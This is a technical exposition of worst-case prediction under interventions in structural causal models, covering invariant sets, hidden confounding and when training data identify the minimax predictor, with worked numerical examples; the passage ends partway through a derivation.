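# Worst-case optimal prediction under interventions, and when training data identify the optimal predictor

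## The prediction problem: interventions, worst-case risk and identification

In statistics and machine learning, worst-case prediction under interventions means predicting an outcome from other measurements, called covariates, when the system that produces the data may change after training. For example, a hospital may switch to a new laboratory test, or people who know how an algorithm scores them may change their behaviour.

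*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that prices car policies by the predicted chance of a claim. The prediction uses the car's colour and its number of safety features. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A customer who picks another colour can get a lower premium without changing the true chance of a claim, while adding safety features changes both the premium and the true chance.

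If an analyst knows exactly how the data arise and which interventions may occur, finding the prediction rule with the smallest worst-case error is an optimization problem. In practice the analyst has only training data, and must also ask whether those data determine the optimal rule. They do not if several explanations fit the data equally well but lead to different optimal rules. A rule can therefore be optimal even though no amount of training data would identify it.

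### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable, that generate each variable from its direct causes, called its causal parents, and a noise term. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) explains how this differs from ordinary regression. As a statistical model, the equation Y = γX + noise describes only a joint distribution of X and Y. As part of an SCM, it also describes a mechanism that produces Y from X and stays the same when someone changes how X arises. Observational data cannot refute that extra assumption.

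An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. It might fix a covariate at a constant or add a random amount to it. The new equations yield a new joint distribution, and the predictor has to perform well on such distributions.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work with three equations:

H = e_H

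X = h₂(H, e_X)

Y = f(X) + h₁(H, e_Y)

Here X stands for the covariates (one or many), Y for the outcome and H for variables that nobody observes. The noise terms e_H, e_X and e_Y are independent of each other. The function f is the causal function. Because H enters the equations for both X and Y, it is a hidden confounder. Write ξ for h₁(H, e_Y), the part of the outcome that does not come through f, and let it have mean zero. Then

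E[Y | X = x] = f(x) + E[ξ | X = x].

A regression of Y on X estimates the left-hand side. If X carries information about H, the last term is generally not zero, and the regression does not recover f, however large the sample. An intervention on X does not change how Y depends on X and H together, but it can change how Y depends on X alone, which is the only relationship a predictor can use.

Christiansen and colleagues treat the SCM as a technical device that must reproduce the training distribution and, through interventions, the test distributions. Its other implications, such as the causal order of the observed variables, may be wrong.

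### Two running examples

Two small models will serve throughout. In both, every noise term has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the rest.

The confounded example has one covariate and a hidden H, also with mean 0 and variance 1:

X = H + e_X, Y = X + H + e_Y.

The variance of X is 2 and its covariance with Y is 3, so ordinary least squares (OLS), the linear fit with the smallest mean squared error on the training distribution, has slope 3/2 = 1.5. Its mean squared error is also 1.5. The causal slope, which is 1, predicts worse on the training distribution because its error, H + e_Y, has variance 2.

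The chain example has two covariates, one a cause of the outcome and the other an effect of it:

Y = X1 + e_Y, X2 = Y + e_2,

where X1 also has mean 0 and variance 1. One might think of Y as the severity of an illness, X1 as an exposure and X2 as a symptom. The difference X2 − X1 equals e_Y + e_2, and the best linear guess of e_Y from that sum is half of it. OLS therefore predicts 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Using X1 alone, the only causal parent, gives an error of 1.

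The chain example has no hidden common cause, but it can be rewritten to fit the three equations above. Christiansen and colleagues substitute the equation for Y into the one for X2, which gives X2 = X1 + e_Y + e_2, and treat e_Y as H. A shift of X2 in the original model is then a shift of the second covariate in the rewritten one. This rewriting does not cover interventions on Y itself, and in models with further hidden variables, a change to a covariate can become a change to H.

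### Worst-case risk and the minimax predictor

The risk of a predictor g under an intervention i is its expected squared error, E_i[(Y − g(X))²], where E_i is the expectation over the distribution that i produces. An intervention class is the set of all interventions that may produce the test distribution. The worst-case risk of g is the supremum of its risk over that class, and a minimax predictor is a function with the smallest worst-case risk.

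*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) illustrates the gap between training and use with a predictor that is trained on data from ten countries but has to work in all the other countries too. Jakobsen notes that an analyst who knew how likely each future distribution was could minimize a weighted average of the risks instead of the worst-case risk. The worst case is the natural target when these probabilities are unavailable, or when one bad failure would outweigh many small gains.

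The minimax predictor depends heavily on the class of interventions. If the class contains only the intervention that does nothing, the minimax predictor is the conditional mean E[Y | X = x], which for both examples is the OLS fit when the noises are Gaussian. If the class contains every possible setting of the covariates, the causal function is minimax. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a case where neither function is the best choice. Ten binary causes determine a binary outcome, except that a hidden noise variable flips it 20% of the time. A covariate W is a nearly exact copy of the hidden flip in two training domains but is unrelated to it in the target domain. In every domain, another covariate, Z, copies the outcome 90% of the time and copies W otherwise.

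A classifier that uses the causes and W errs in 1% and 4% of training cases and in 49% of target cases. One that uses only the causes errs in 20% everywhere. A classifier that reports Z errs in 3% and 5% of training cases and in 4% of target cases, even though Z does not cause the outcome.

### Three terms in the risk

A short calculation explains why such different functions can win. As long as interventions act on X and leave H and the equation for Y alone, the error of any predictor g is (f(X) − g(X)) + ξ. Squaring and averaging gives the decomposition of Christiansen and colleagues:

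E_i[(Y − g(X))²] = E_i[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2 E_i[ξ (f(X) − g(X))].

The first term is the squared distance between the predictor and the causal function. The second is the variance of the noise in Y, which is the same for every predictor and every intervention in the class. The third is a cross term that comes from the dependence between X and ξ. The terms for the training distributions of the two examples are as follows.

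| Example | Predictor | Squared distance from f | Noise variance | Cross term | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | OLS: 1.5 X | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Confounded | Causal: X | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Chain | OLS: 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Chain | Causal: X1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The causal function has the same risk under every intervention on the covariates, because the first and third terms are zero for it. Any other function has lower risk than f only if its cross term is negative and larger in absolute value than the first term, which measures its distance from f. In both examples, the first term for OLS is 0.5 and the cross term is −1, so its risk is 0.5 lower than that of f.

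Most of the results in later sections depend on the cross term. A confounding-removing intervention makes X independent of H, which sets the cross term to zero, so no function predicts better than f. A confounding-preserving intervention, such as adding an independent amount to X, keeps H's contribution to X intact, so a function other than f may keep its advantage. Other interventions can reverse the sign of the term, and then the adjustment that reduced the error in training increases it. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) derives the same three terms for linear models with bounded shifts, where the permitted size of the shift affects only the squared distance.

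### What the training distribution determines

The minimax predictor is a property of the SCM, and many SCMs can produce the same training data. Jakobsen gives a pair of confounded models with different causal slopes and one and the same distribution of X and Y. The confounded example has such a twin too. Keep X = H + e_X, but let

Y = 2X − H + e_Y.

The causal slope is now 2 and the confounder lowers Y where before it raised it. Yet X still has variance 2, Y still has variance 6 and their covariance is still 3. If all noises are Gaussian, the two joint distributions are identical. A third model, with no confounding at all, also fits: Y = 1.5X plus independent noise of variance 1.5. More data of the same kind would never separate the three. (Non-Gaussian noise can help, since some linear models with such noise do reveal the causal function.)

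Christiansen and colleagues turn this difficulty into a definition. Fix a class of models, a class of interventions and a set of candidate functions. The training distribution of a model M admits distribution generalization if for every ε > 0 there is a single candidate f_ε such that

sup_i E_{M′(i)}[(Y − f_ε(X))²] ≤ inf_g sup_i E_{M′(i)}[(Y − g(X))²] + ε

for every model M′ in the class that has the same training distribution as M. Here M′(i) is the model M′ after intervention i, sup_i takes the worst intervention, and inf_g takes the best candidate.

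A single function must be nearly minimax in every model that fits the training data, and the analyst must choose it without knowing which of those models is true. The right-hand side is based on the lowest worst-case risk achievable in the same model, so a predictor with a large risk can still qualify if no other predictor would do much better there. The definition includes the small margin ε because in some problems no candidate attains the infimum.

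Distribution generalization fails for the Gaussian twins when the class of interventions makes the causal function minimax. The optimal slope is then 1 in the first model and 2 in the second, and the halfway slope of 1.5 falls short in both by an amount that does not shrink. If the class contains only the intervention that does nothing, generalization holds trivially, because the conditional mean is optimal in all three models and the training distribution determines it. Generalization therefore does not always require knowledge of the causal function.

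Training data identify the optimal predictor if all models with the same training distribution also agree on every test distribution. Christiansen and colleagues point out that this condition is not always necessary. Identification also depends on the range of the covariates. Two causal functions may coincide wherever training data lie and differ elsewhere, so if interventions move X outside the training range, only an assumption about how functions extrapolate can determine which predictor is optimal. For predictors that are conditional means given some of the covariates and are the same in every environment, Kühne and colleagues state that it is sufficient for the means to be continuous and for the test covariates to stay within the combined range of the training environments. The definition also covers several environments, since the model can include an environment label as another observed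 variable.

When the definition is not satisfied, an analyst can still minimize a bound on the worst-case risk. Kostin and colleagues look for the predictor that minimizes the largest risk over all models that fit the training distributions and all test distributions each model allows. Jalaldoust and colleagues similarly bound the risk using the training distributions and a causal graph. These bounds describe what an analyst can guarantee without knowing the true model, which is a weaker goal than finding a predictor that is nearly optimal in that model.

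### Why interventions and not a ball

*Distributionally robust optimization*, an older approach, guards against all test distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, usually that of the training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the general form of this set for one family of distances, the φ-divergences, as all distributions P whose divergence from the reference is at most r. The analyst chooses the radius r and doesn't need to know anything about causes.

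Distance from the training distribution is a poor guide to which distributions can occur. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma. A ball large enough to hold the relevant changes may also hold distributions that the mechanism cannot produce, and a smaller ball may leave relevant changes out. The confounded example shows both problems. Under any intervention on X, the difference Y − X keeps its variance of 2, yet every ball around the training distribution contains distributions where that variance is slightly larger. A predictor chosen for the ball gives up accuracy to guard against them. Fixing a continuous covariate at a constant, meanwhile, produces a distribution at infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence (a common φ-divergence) from the training distribution, so no Kullback–Leibler ball contains it, whatever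 its radius. A predictor can nevertheless do well on test distributions that are very far from the training distribution by any usual measure, which is a main reason Christiansen and colleagues start from interventions.

A ball of distributions around the training distribution suits some problems. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017), Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen mention adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier fail, as a case for a ball in the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far probability mass has to move. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also observe that causal inference is a form of distributional robustness, in which the distributions produced by all interventions on X replace the ball.

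The intervention approach requires someone to believe the SCM. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, avoid this by bounding the second moments of the test distribution by the average of two training environments' moment matrices plus a multiple of a matrix built from their difference. They need no causal model, only finite second moments, and they obtain an exact formula for the worst-case risk of any linear predictor. Since the training moments define the class of test distributions, they also determine a minimax linear predictor, so the identification problem of the Gaussian twins does not arise. But the analyst then needs some reason to expect that future distributions will respect the bound, and the most obvious source is knowledge of which mechanisms can and cannot change.

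## Arbitrary changes to the covariates, with no hidden confounding

Suppose the equation for the outcome Y stays the same, no hidden variable affects both the covariates and Y, and the equations for the covariates may change in any way. Then the conditional mean of Y given its causal parents has the smallest worst-case risk. The proof takes a few lines and does not require linear equations, but it does require the intervention class to include changes that make all the other covariates useless for prediction.

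### The theorem for invariant sets

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a version that covers any invariant set, of which the parents are one example. They work with several training distributions, which they call tasks, and a test task whose outcomes the analyst never sees. They assume that some subset S of the covariates is invariant, meaning that Y has the same conditional distribution given S in every task. Covariate shift, an older assumption, is the case where S contains all the covariates. If the tasks arise from interventions that do not change the equation for Y, the parents form an invariant set, because they and an independent noise term still generate Y in the same way.

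Write X_S for the covariates in S, X_N for the remaining ones, and f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S] for the conditional mean. Let C_S be the class of all distributions in which Y has the same conditional distribution given X_S as in training. (A technical condition requires them all to have densities with respect to one common product measure.) Theorem 4 of the 2018 paper states that f_S is minimax over C_S among all continuous functions g:

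sup_{P in C_S} E_P[(Y − f_S(X))²] ≤ sup_{P in C_S} E_P[(Y − g(X))²].

Theorem 1 is the linear case. There the analyst can estimate f_S by pooling the training tasks and regressing Y on X_S alone.

### Why no rival does better

The proof starts with any rival g and any distribution Q in the class, with density q. It then constructs a second distribution P with density

p(x_S, x_N, y) = q(x_S, y) · q(x_N).

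The pair (X_S, Y) has the same distribution under P as under Q, so P also belongs to C_S. The remaining covariates keep their distribution too, but they are independent of X_S and Y. In the illness version of the chain example, with S containing only the exposure X1, this amounts to giving each patient the symptom score of a random other patient.

Now fix the shuffled covariates at some value x_N. The rival becomes a function of X_S alone, and no function of X_S has a smaller squared error than the conditional mean f_S. Averaging over x_N preserves the inequality:

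E_P[(Y − g(X))²] = ∫ q(x_N) E_Q[(Y − g(X_S, x_N))²] dx_N ≥ E_Q[(Y − f_S(X))²].

So for every distribution Q in the class, there is another under which g does at least as badly as f_S does under Q. The worst case of g is therefore no better than that of f_S.

The proof uses squared error only in the step where x_N is fixed, so the theorem is easy to extend to other losses. Kühne and colleagues prove it for every loss whose expected value is smallest exactly when the prediction equals the mean, provided the worst-case risk of f_S is finite. For a binary outcome, this includes the log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared error of a predicted probability. Their version also allows discontinuous competing predictors. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (Visentin and Cheridito, 2025) goes further, allowing several outcomes at once and any objective that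 is the expected value of a function of the outcome and the prediction. The optimal predictor is then the function of the parents that minimizes this objective in training, which for absolute error is the conditional median.

Visentin and Cheridito also require the parents' test values to lie within the range of the training values, and they point out that the 2018 theorem needs this condition too. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that Y is linear in X_S.

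### The chain example with the symptom replaced by noise

In the chain example, Y = X1 + e_Y and X2 = Y + e_2. OLS predicts 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 and has a risk of 0.5 on the training distribution, against 1 for X1 alone. Now let an intervention replace X2 by independent noise with mean 0 and variance v. The error of the OLS predictor becomes

Y − 0.5 X1 − 0.5 X2 = 0.5 X1 + e_Y − 0.5 X2,

and its risk is 0.25 + 1 + 0.25v = 1.25 + 0.25v. The predictor X1 keeps its risk of 1.

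OLS has higher risk than the causal function even when v = 0 and X2 is always zero, because it gives X1 only half the weight that the causal function does. In the three-term decomposition, the cross term of −1 that gave OLS its advantage is now zero, and the squared distance from the causal function is 0.25 + 0.25v, so the risk of OLS grows without limit as v grows.

Shuffling the symptom scores keeps the variance of X2 at its training value of 3, so the risk of OLS is 2. If the scores are shuffled in a fraction p of future uses and the rest follow the training distribution, OLS has an average risk of 0.5 + 1.5p, which is below 1 when p is less than one third. OLS is the better choice if the symptom measure rarely fails and an occasional large error is tolerable.

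### Every invariant set is optimal for its own class

The class C_S depends on S, so each invariant set is optimal for a different collection of test distributions. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one set over another. The chain example, with Gaussian noises, has several invariant sets, depending on which equations may change.

| Equations that may change | Invariant set | Conditional mean of Y | Risk under every allowed change |
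|---|---|---|---|
| X2 only | Empty set | 0 | 2 |
| X2 only | X1 | X1 | 1 |
| X1 only | X1 | X1 | 1 |
| X1 only | X1 and X2 | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 | 0.5 |
| X1 and X2 | X1 | X1 | 1 |

When only X2 may change, the distribution of Y stays the same, so even the empty set is invariant. Its predictor is the constant 0, with a risk of 2. By the theorem, this constant is minimax over all distributions with the same distribution of Y, including ones where the exposure is unrelated to the illness. Such distributions cannot occur in the chain example if interventions do not change the equation for Y.

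When only X1 may change, the OLS predictor's risk stays at 0.5, while the risk of the predictor based on the causal parent is 1. The causal-parent predictor is still minimax over its own class, but that class includes distributions with shuffled symptom scores, which an intervention on X1 cannot produce. Kühne and colleagues make the same criticism of the theorem, that a class defined by S may contain many shifts that the real interventions can't cause.

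For the parent set in the chain example, the match is exact if both covariate equations may change freely and the new equation for X2 may use X1 as well as Y. Any distribution with the same conditional distribution of Y given X1 then corresponds to some choice of the two equations, so the theorem answers the original question directly. When the interventions cannot act on some of the outcome's effects, a larger invariant set, the stable blanket, can predict better than the parents.

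### When the causal function is the only solution

Theorem 4 shows that f_S solves the minimax problem, but there may be other solutions. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) credits Meinshausen (2018) with showing that the causal function is the only solution if it is linear and interventions of any strength can act on all variables except Y.

Bing and colleagues extend this to nonlinear functions with additive noise, Y = f(X) + e_Y. Their intervention class consists of all interventions that set every covariate to a constant. Take a rival g that differs from f at some point a, and set the covariates to a. The noise e_Y has mean zero and does not depend on the constants, so

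E[(Y − g(X))²] = (f(a) − g(a))² + Var(e_Y),

which is larger than Var(e_Y), the risk of f under every intervention in the class. A single point of disagreement is enough to make the rival strictly worse. Bing and colleagues assume that Y does not cause any of the covariates, but the same calculation works in the chain example, because setting X2 to a constant cuts its link with Y.

Uniqueness requires interventions that reach every point. If they always set X1 to 1, for instance, the constant prediction 1 is as good as the causal function. For linear predictors, though, interventions need not set the covariates to constants. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the causal function is the unique solution when interventions create unlimited variability in all directions of the covariate space. In the chain example, adding an independent shift with variance u to X2 adds b²u to the risk of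 any linear predictor that gives X2 a weight of b. If u has no upper limit, every predictor with a nonzero b has an infinite worst-case risk.

Sometimes the analyst cannot observe the causal variables and only has measurements that are an invertible function of them, such as the pixels of an image. Bing and colleagues show that the minimax function from measurements to outcome is still unique on the values the measurements can take. But many pairs of a representation and a function on top of it produce that same predictor, so the analyst can predict robustly without recovering the causal variables, and would need more than worst-case prediction to recover them.

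### Risk that varies with the parents

The causal function's constant risk depends on the noise being additive, as Kühne and colleagues note. With other kinds of noise, the best function of the parents remains the same, but Y may be harder to predict at some values of the parents than at others, so an intervention that makes those values more common raises the risk.

For example, suppose Y is binary and equals 1 with probability 0.5 when X1 = 0 and with probability 0.9 when X1 = 1. The causal predictor outputs these probabilities. Its mean squared error is 0.25 when X1 = 0 and 0.09 when X1 = 1, so an intervention on X1 can produce any risk between 0.09 and 0.25.

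This also makes the minimax predictor non-unique. A predictor that always reports 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 in every case, so its worst-case risk equals that of the causal predictor, and both are minimax. Yet the causal predictor is never worse and has a much smaller error when X1 = 1. The worst-case criterion doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the risk under the hardest intervention. Choosing between two minimax predictors therefore requires comparing their risks under other interventions.

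### What several training tasks can identify

The absence of hidden confounding does not make a single training distribution sufficient. If all noises in the chain example are Gaussian, a reversed chain produces exactly the same joint distribution:

Y = (2/3) X2 + noise of variance 2/3, X1 = 0.5 Y + noise of variance 0.5,

where X2 has variance 3. In the reversed model the symptom causes the illness, and the minimax predictor for arbitrary covariate changes is (2/3) X2. Choosing X1 would be a serious mistake there, since an intervention could set X1 to a constant c and raise the risk to 2 + c².

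A second training task can separate the two models. Suppose X2 is independent noise in this task. The slope of Y on X1 is still 1, but the slope of Y on X2 falls from 2/3 to 0, so X2 cannot be Y's only parent if no intervention acted on Y. Only the empty set and {X1} remain invariant, and {X1} has the smaller training error.

Suppose instead that the second task changes only the variance of X1, from 1 to 4. The slope of Y on X2 alone moves from 2/3 to 5/6, so X2 alone is not an invariant set, but the conditional distribution of Y given both X1 and X2 is the same in both tasks. An analyst who picks the invariant set with the smallest error then selects both covariates, for a training risk of 0.5. If a later intervention shuffles the symptom scores while X1 has its original variance, the risk is 2, and the analyst could not have foreseen this even with more data from the same two tasks.

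Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that an analyst can test whether a set is invariant across the training tasks, but has to assume that it remains invariant in the test task. They doubt that any nontrivial guarantee is possible without an assumption of this type. Labelled data from the test task would make the assumption testable. Kühne and colleagues similarly conclude that methods that search for invariant sets may select a set that fails after deployment, even with infinite training data.

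The search method of the 2018 paper regresses Y on each subset of the covariates and tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in every task. Of the subsets that pass, it keeps the one with the smallest error on held-out data. With many covariates, the analyst can first discard irrelevant ones with the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, or instead use a greedy search that adds or removes one covariate at a time.

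The 2018 method differs from an earlier one by Peters and colleagues, who wanted to find causes and therefore kept only the covariates that all invariant sets share. When all tasks are identical, every subset is invariant, so the earlier method uses no covariates, while the 2018 method uses all of them. Using all of them is better if the test task resembles the training tasks, but much riskier if it does not.

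### The transfer experiments of 2018

In simulations with three causes of Y and three other covariates, the search recovered an invariant set once it had more than four training tasks, with 4,000 examples in each. With more than five tasks, it performed about as well as a regression on the true causes. With 15 causes and 15 other covariates, a full search was infeasible, and the greedy version outperformed the other methods that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tried.

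Another simulation tested which covariates the method keeps. When the training tasks contained no interventions, it selected all covariates. When they contained interventions on one, two or three non-causal covariates, it excluded those covariates in most of the 100 repetitions but usually kept the other non-causal covariates. The chain example leads us to expect this, because training data can only show that a covariate is unreliable if its relation to Y changed across the training tasks.

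The test on real data used the activity of 6,170 genes in yeast, with 160 measurements of unmodified yeast and 1,479 measurements each taken after one known gene was deleted. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treated these as two training tasks, predicted the activity of one gene from that of ten others, and tested each predictor on a single deletion held out of training. In 39 problems, the deleted gene was a cause of the target gene. In another 269, it was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause.

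Ordinary regression on the pooled data worked well in the 39 causal problems and made large errors in the others. Predicting the target's mean, without any covariates, showed the opposite pattern. The invariant sets gave reasonable predictions in both groups, and in the non-causal problems they led to fewer severe errors than pooled regression. Each test point comes from a drastic intervention on one covariate, so these results support the theory in the setting where it matters most. The evidence is limited because each problem has only one test point and the causal labels come from a statistical definition applied to gene activity data.

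On a dataset of school results, the method did no better or worse than pooling. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suspect that the schools did not differ enough for invariance to matter.

They also proved a result about average error when an effect of the outcome follows X2 = γY + e_2 and γ varies randomly from task to task. If γ has mean zero, pooled regression has at least as large an average test error as regression on the invariant set. If the mean is not zero, the same holds once γ varies enough. In the chain example, the OLS predictor trained with γ = 1 has average risk 0.5 + 0.5s² if γ has mean 1 and variance s² in later tasks. Once s² exceeds 1, predicting from the parent X1 is therefore better even for an analyst who cares only about average error.

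### Error as interventions grow stronger

Visentin and Cheridito studied how quickly a non-causal predictor loses its advantage. They generated a random linear Gaussian model with ten variables in a fixed order, including each possible edge from an earlier to a later variable with probability 0.5. They drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1 and gave every noise term variance 1. Variables 5 and 6 were the outcomes. They fitted one regression using only the parents of these two variables and another using all eight remaining variables.

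For each test intervention, Visentin and Cheridito picked one of the eight covariates at random and gave it a new linear equation with the same parents and the same noise. They measured each intervention's strength by the average absolute difference between the outputs of the old and new equations. They recorded the worst mean squared error and the worst R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the predictor explains) at different strengths.

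For weak interventions, the regression on all variables did better, because the effects of the outcomes help predict them. As the interventions grew stronger, its worst-case error rose rapidly, while that of the causal regression stayed stable. The increase began with the least favourable interventions. Visentin and Cheridito conclude that non-causal predictors can still be close to optimal where only mild shifts are likely.

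The chain example reproduces this pattern. Let an intervention change the coefficient in X2 = γY + e_2, which was 1 in training.

| γ at test | Risk of OLS | Risk of X1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 |

A moderately stronger link between illness and symptom lowers the error of OLS, while a weaker or reversed link raises it. Many changes are therefore harmless even when the worst ones raise the error substantially. If γ can move by at most D in either direction, the worst-case risk of OLS is 0.5 + 0.5D + 0.5D², which passes 1 at D ≈ 0.62. That is an intervention strength of about 0.70 by Visentin and Cheridito's measure.

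Their experiment tested the choice of predictor and not the search for the parents, since they assumed the analyst already knew the causal graph. They also trained the causal regression on synthetic data. They fitted several generative models to 10,000 observations and drew 10,000 new ones from each model for training. When the generative model ignored the causal graph, the regression remained stable under interventions, but its worst-case error was clearly higher than with a model built around the graph. Choosing the right covariates kept the error from growing with the interventions, but an inaccurate estimate of how Y depends on its parents still made the predictions worse.

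## A hidden common cause of the covariates and the outcome

Interventions on the covariates don't change the distribution of Y given its observed parents when there is no hidden confounding, but they can when the covariates and Y share a hidden cause. In the confounded example, X = H + e_X and Y = X + H + e_Y, where H is hidden, so X is the only observed parent of Y. X also carries information about H, and an intervention on X can change how much. For instance, X could be years of schooling, Y earnings and H an unrecorded advantage of upbringing.

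If the noises are Gaussian, H and e_X contribute equally to X, so the best guess of H given X is X/2, and the mean of Y given X = x is x + x/2 = 1.5x. The extra 0.5x improves predictions as long as the way people get their schooling doesn't change. The next table gives the effect of three Gaussian interventions on X.

| Intervention | New equation for X | Mean of Y given X = x | Risk of OLS (1.5X) | Risk of the causal function (X) |
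|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | H + e_X | 1.5x | 1.5 | 2 |
| Add an independent shift S of variance 1 | H + e_X + S | 1.33x | 1.75 | 2 |
| Replace X by independent noise N of variance 2 | N | x | 2.5 | 2 |
| Reverse the influence of H | −H + e_X | 0.5x | 3.5 | 2 |

The set {X} is not invariant here, because the conditional mean of Y given X differs from row to row. The empty set is not invariant either, because the variance of Y changes. The theorem for invariant sets therefore does not apply.

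The difference Y − X = H + e_Y does keep its distribution in every row. For confounded models, *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) calls a function g invariant if Y − g(X) has the same distribution under every allowed intervention. The causal function is always invariant in this sense, which explains its constant risk of 2. Whether that risk is the best achievable depends on how the interventions affect the link between X and H.

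### Removing or preserving the confounding

Christiansen and colleagues define two types of intervention. One type, the confounding-removing intervention, makes X independent of H. A lottery that assigned years of schooling would do this, as does the intervention in the third row of the table.

Under a confounding-preserving intervention, H affects the new X only through h₂(H, e_X), the same term through which it affected X in training. The new covariate is φ(h₂(H, e_X), I), where I is independent noise and φ is the same formula for every model in the class. If there are observed exogenous variables, φ may use them as well. For example, a programme might give each person a random amount of schooling on top of what they would have had anyway, which is the shift in the second row.

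The two types overlap. Setting X to a constant removes the confounding and also counts as confounding-preserving, because φ may ignore its first argument. Setting X to e_X alone removes the confounding but is not generally confounding-preserving, since no fixed formula can extract e_X from the sum H + e_X. The reversal in the last row belongs to neither type.

An intervention's type also depends on how the analyst writes the model. In the chain example with e_Y in the role of H, X2 = X1 + H + e_2. Replacing X2 by independent noise removes the confounding, while shifting X2 preserves it. Setting X1 to a constant c gives X2 = c + H + e_2, which still depends on H. Christiansen and colleagues count this intervention as neither type, because the new X2 depends on how strongly X1 affects Y. That strength can differ between models, so no single φ describes the intervention in all of them.

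### One confounding-removing intervention is enough

Christiansen and colleagues show in Proposition 3.1 that the causal function is minimax if the class contains at least one confounding-removing intervention. The other interventions in the class may change X in any way, as long as they don't change H or the equation for Y.

For the proof, recall that the causal function f has risk E[ξ²] under every intervention, where ξ is the part of Y that does not come through f. Under a confounding-removing intervention i₀, the cross term is zero for any rival g, so

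E_{i₀}[(Y − g(X))²] = E_{i₀}[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] ≥ E[ξ²].

The worst-case risk of g is at least its risk under i₀, and therefore at least E[ξ²], which is the worst-case risk of f.

In the confounded example, let an intervention replace X by a variable that is independent of H and has second moment v = E[X²]. The error of a predictor with slope b is (1 − b)X + H + e_Y, so its risk is

(1 − b)² v + 2.

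Slope 1 minimizes this for every v. The OLS slope of 1.5 has risk 2 + 0.25v, which is 2.5 if X keeps its training variance and 27 if v = 100.

The solution f in the proposition need not be unique. Suppose the class contains only the training distribution and the intervention that sets X to zero. Every slope then has risk 2 under the intervention, and slopes between 1 and 2 have training risk of at most 2. These slopes are therefore all minimax, including the OLS slope, which has a lower training risk than f.

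As in the chain example, the causal function can have the larger average risk when interventions that remove the confounding are rare. Suppose an intervention replaces X with noise of variance 2 in a fraction p of future cases, and the rest follow the training distribution. The slope with the smallest average risk is then 1 + (1 − p)/2. For p = 0.1, this slope is 1.45 and its average risk is about 1.6, compared with 2 for the causal slope.

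### Interventions that free only some covariates

Proposition 3.1 needs an intervention that makes all the covariates jointly independent of H. Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, studied interventions that make only some of the covariates independent of the hidden variables. In their simulation, a hidden U1 affects X1 and Y, and a hidden U2 affects X2 and Y. Interventions on an outside variable Z can remove the effect of U1 on X1, but they never affect X2.

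Suppose Y = X1 + X2 + U1 + U2 and X2 = U2 + e_2, with all hidden variables and noises standard Gaussian. Even after an intervention cuts the link between U1 and X1, X2 still predicts U2, and the best guess of U2 is X2/2. The predictor X1 + 1.5 X2 then has risk 1.5, while the causal function X1 + X2 has risk 2. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the minimax predictor in such cases is the conditional mean of Y given X under the intervention that cuts the link. Their result requires that no intervention moves the variables outside their training range and that the intervention cutting the link leaves the range of X unchanged.

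Saengkyongam and colleagues trained several predictors on 3,000 simulated observations and tested them under increasingly strong interventions. The causal function had the most stable error, but it did poorly under weak interventions because it did not use the information about U2. A predictor fitted to have errors that were both small and independent of Z gave the best compromise. The error of ordinary regression rose markedly as the interventions grew stronger.

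Invariance alone therefore does not single out the causal function. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their criterion, which requires the expected squared error to be the same at every predicted value. Under hidden confounding, a function that uses the confounded covariates may satisfy this criterion and have a smaller risk than the causal function. Kühne and colleagues modeled one of their assumptions on the idea of a confounding-removing intervention. This assumption guarantees that a particular invariant set is optimal.

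### When the confounding always remains

If every intervention preserves the confounding, the causal function can still be minimax provided the interventions are strong enough. Let an intervention add an independent shift of variance u to X in the confounded example. The risk of slope b is then

(1 − b)²(2 + u) + 2(1 − b) + 2.

The middle term, the cross term, does not depend on u. The first term grows with u unless b = 1, so if u has no upper limit, only the causal slope has a finite worst-case risk. For a known u, the best slope is 1 + 1/(2 + u), with risk 2 − 1/(2 + u). At u = 98 this risk is 1.99, so even an analyst who knew u would gain almost nothing over f.

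Proposition 3.2, the uniqueness result for linear predictors mentioned earlier, assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of E_i[XXᵀ] has no upper bound over the class. This eigenvalue is the smallest mean square of any linear combination of the covariates whose weight vector has length one, so the interventions must be able to create arbitrarily large variation in every direction at once.

With a limit on the shifts, the minimax slope can differ from 1, and the next question is by how much. Proposition 3.3 bounds the distance. Let D_i be the root mean squared difference between f and a rival g under intervention i, and let s be the standard deviation of ξ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cross term is at least −2D_i s, so the risk of g is at least

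D_i² − 2D_i s + s².

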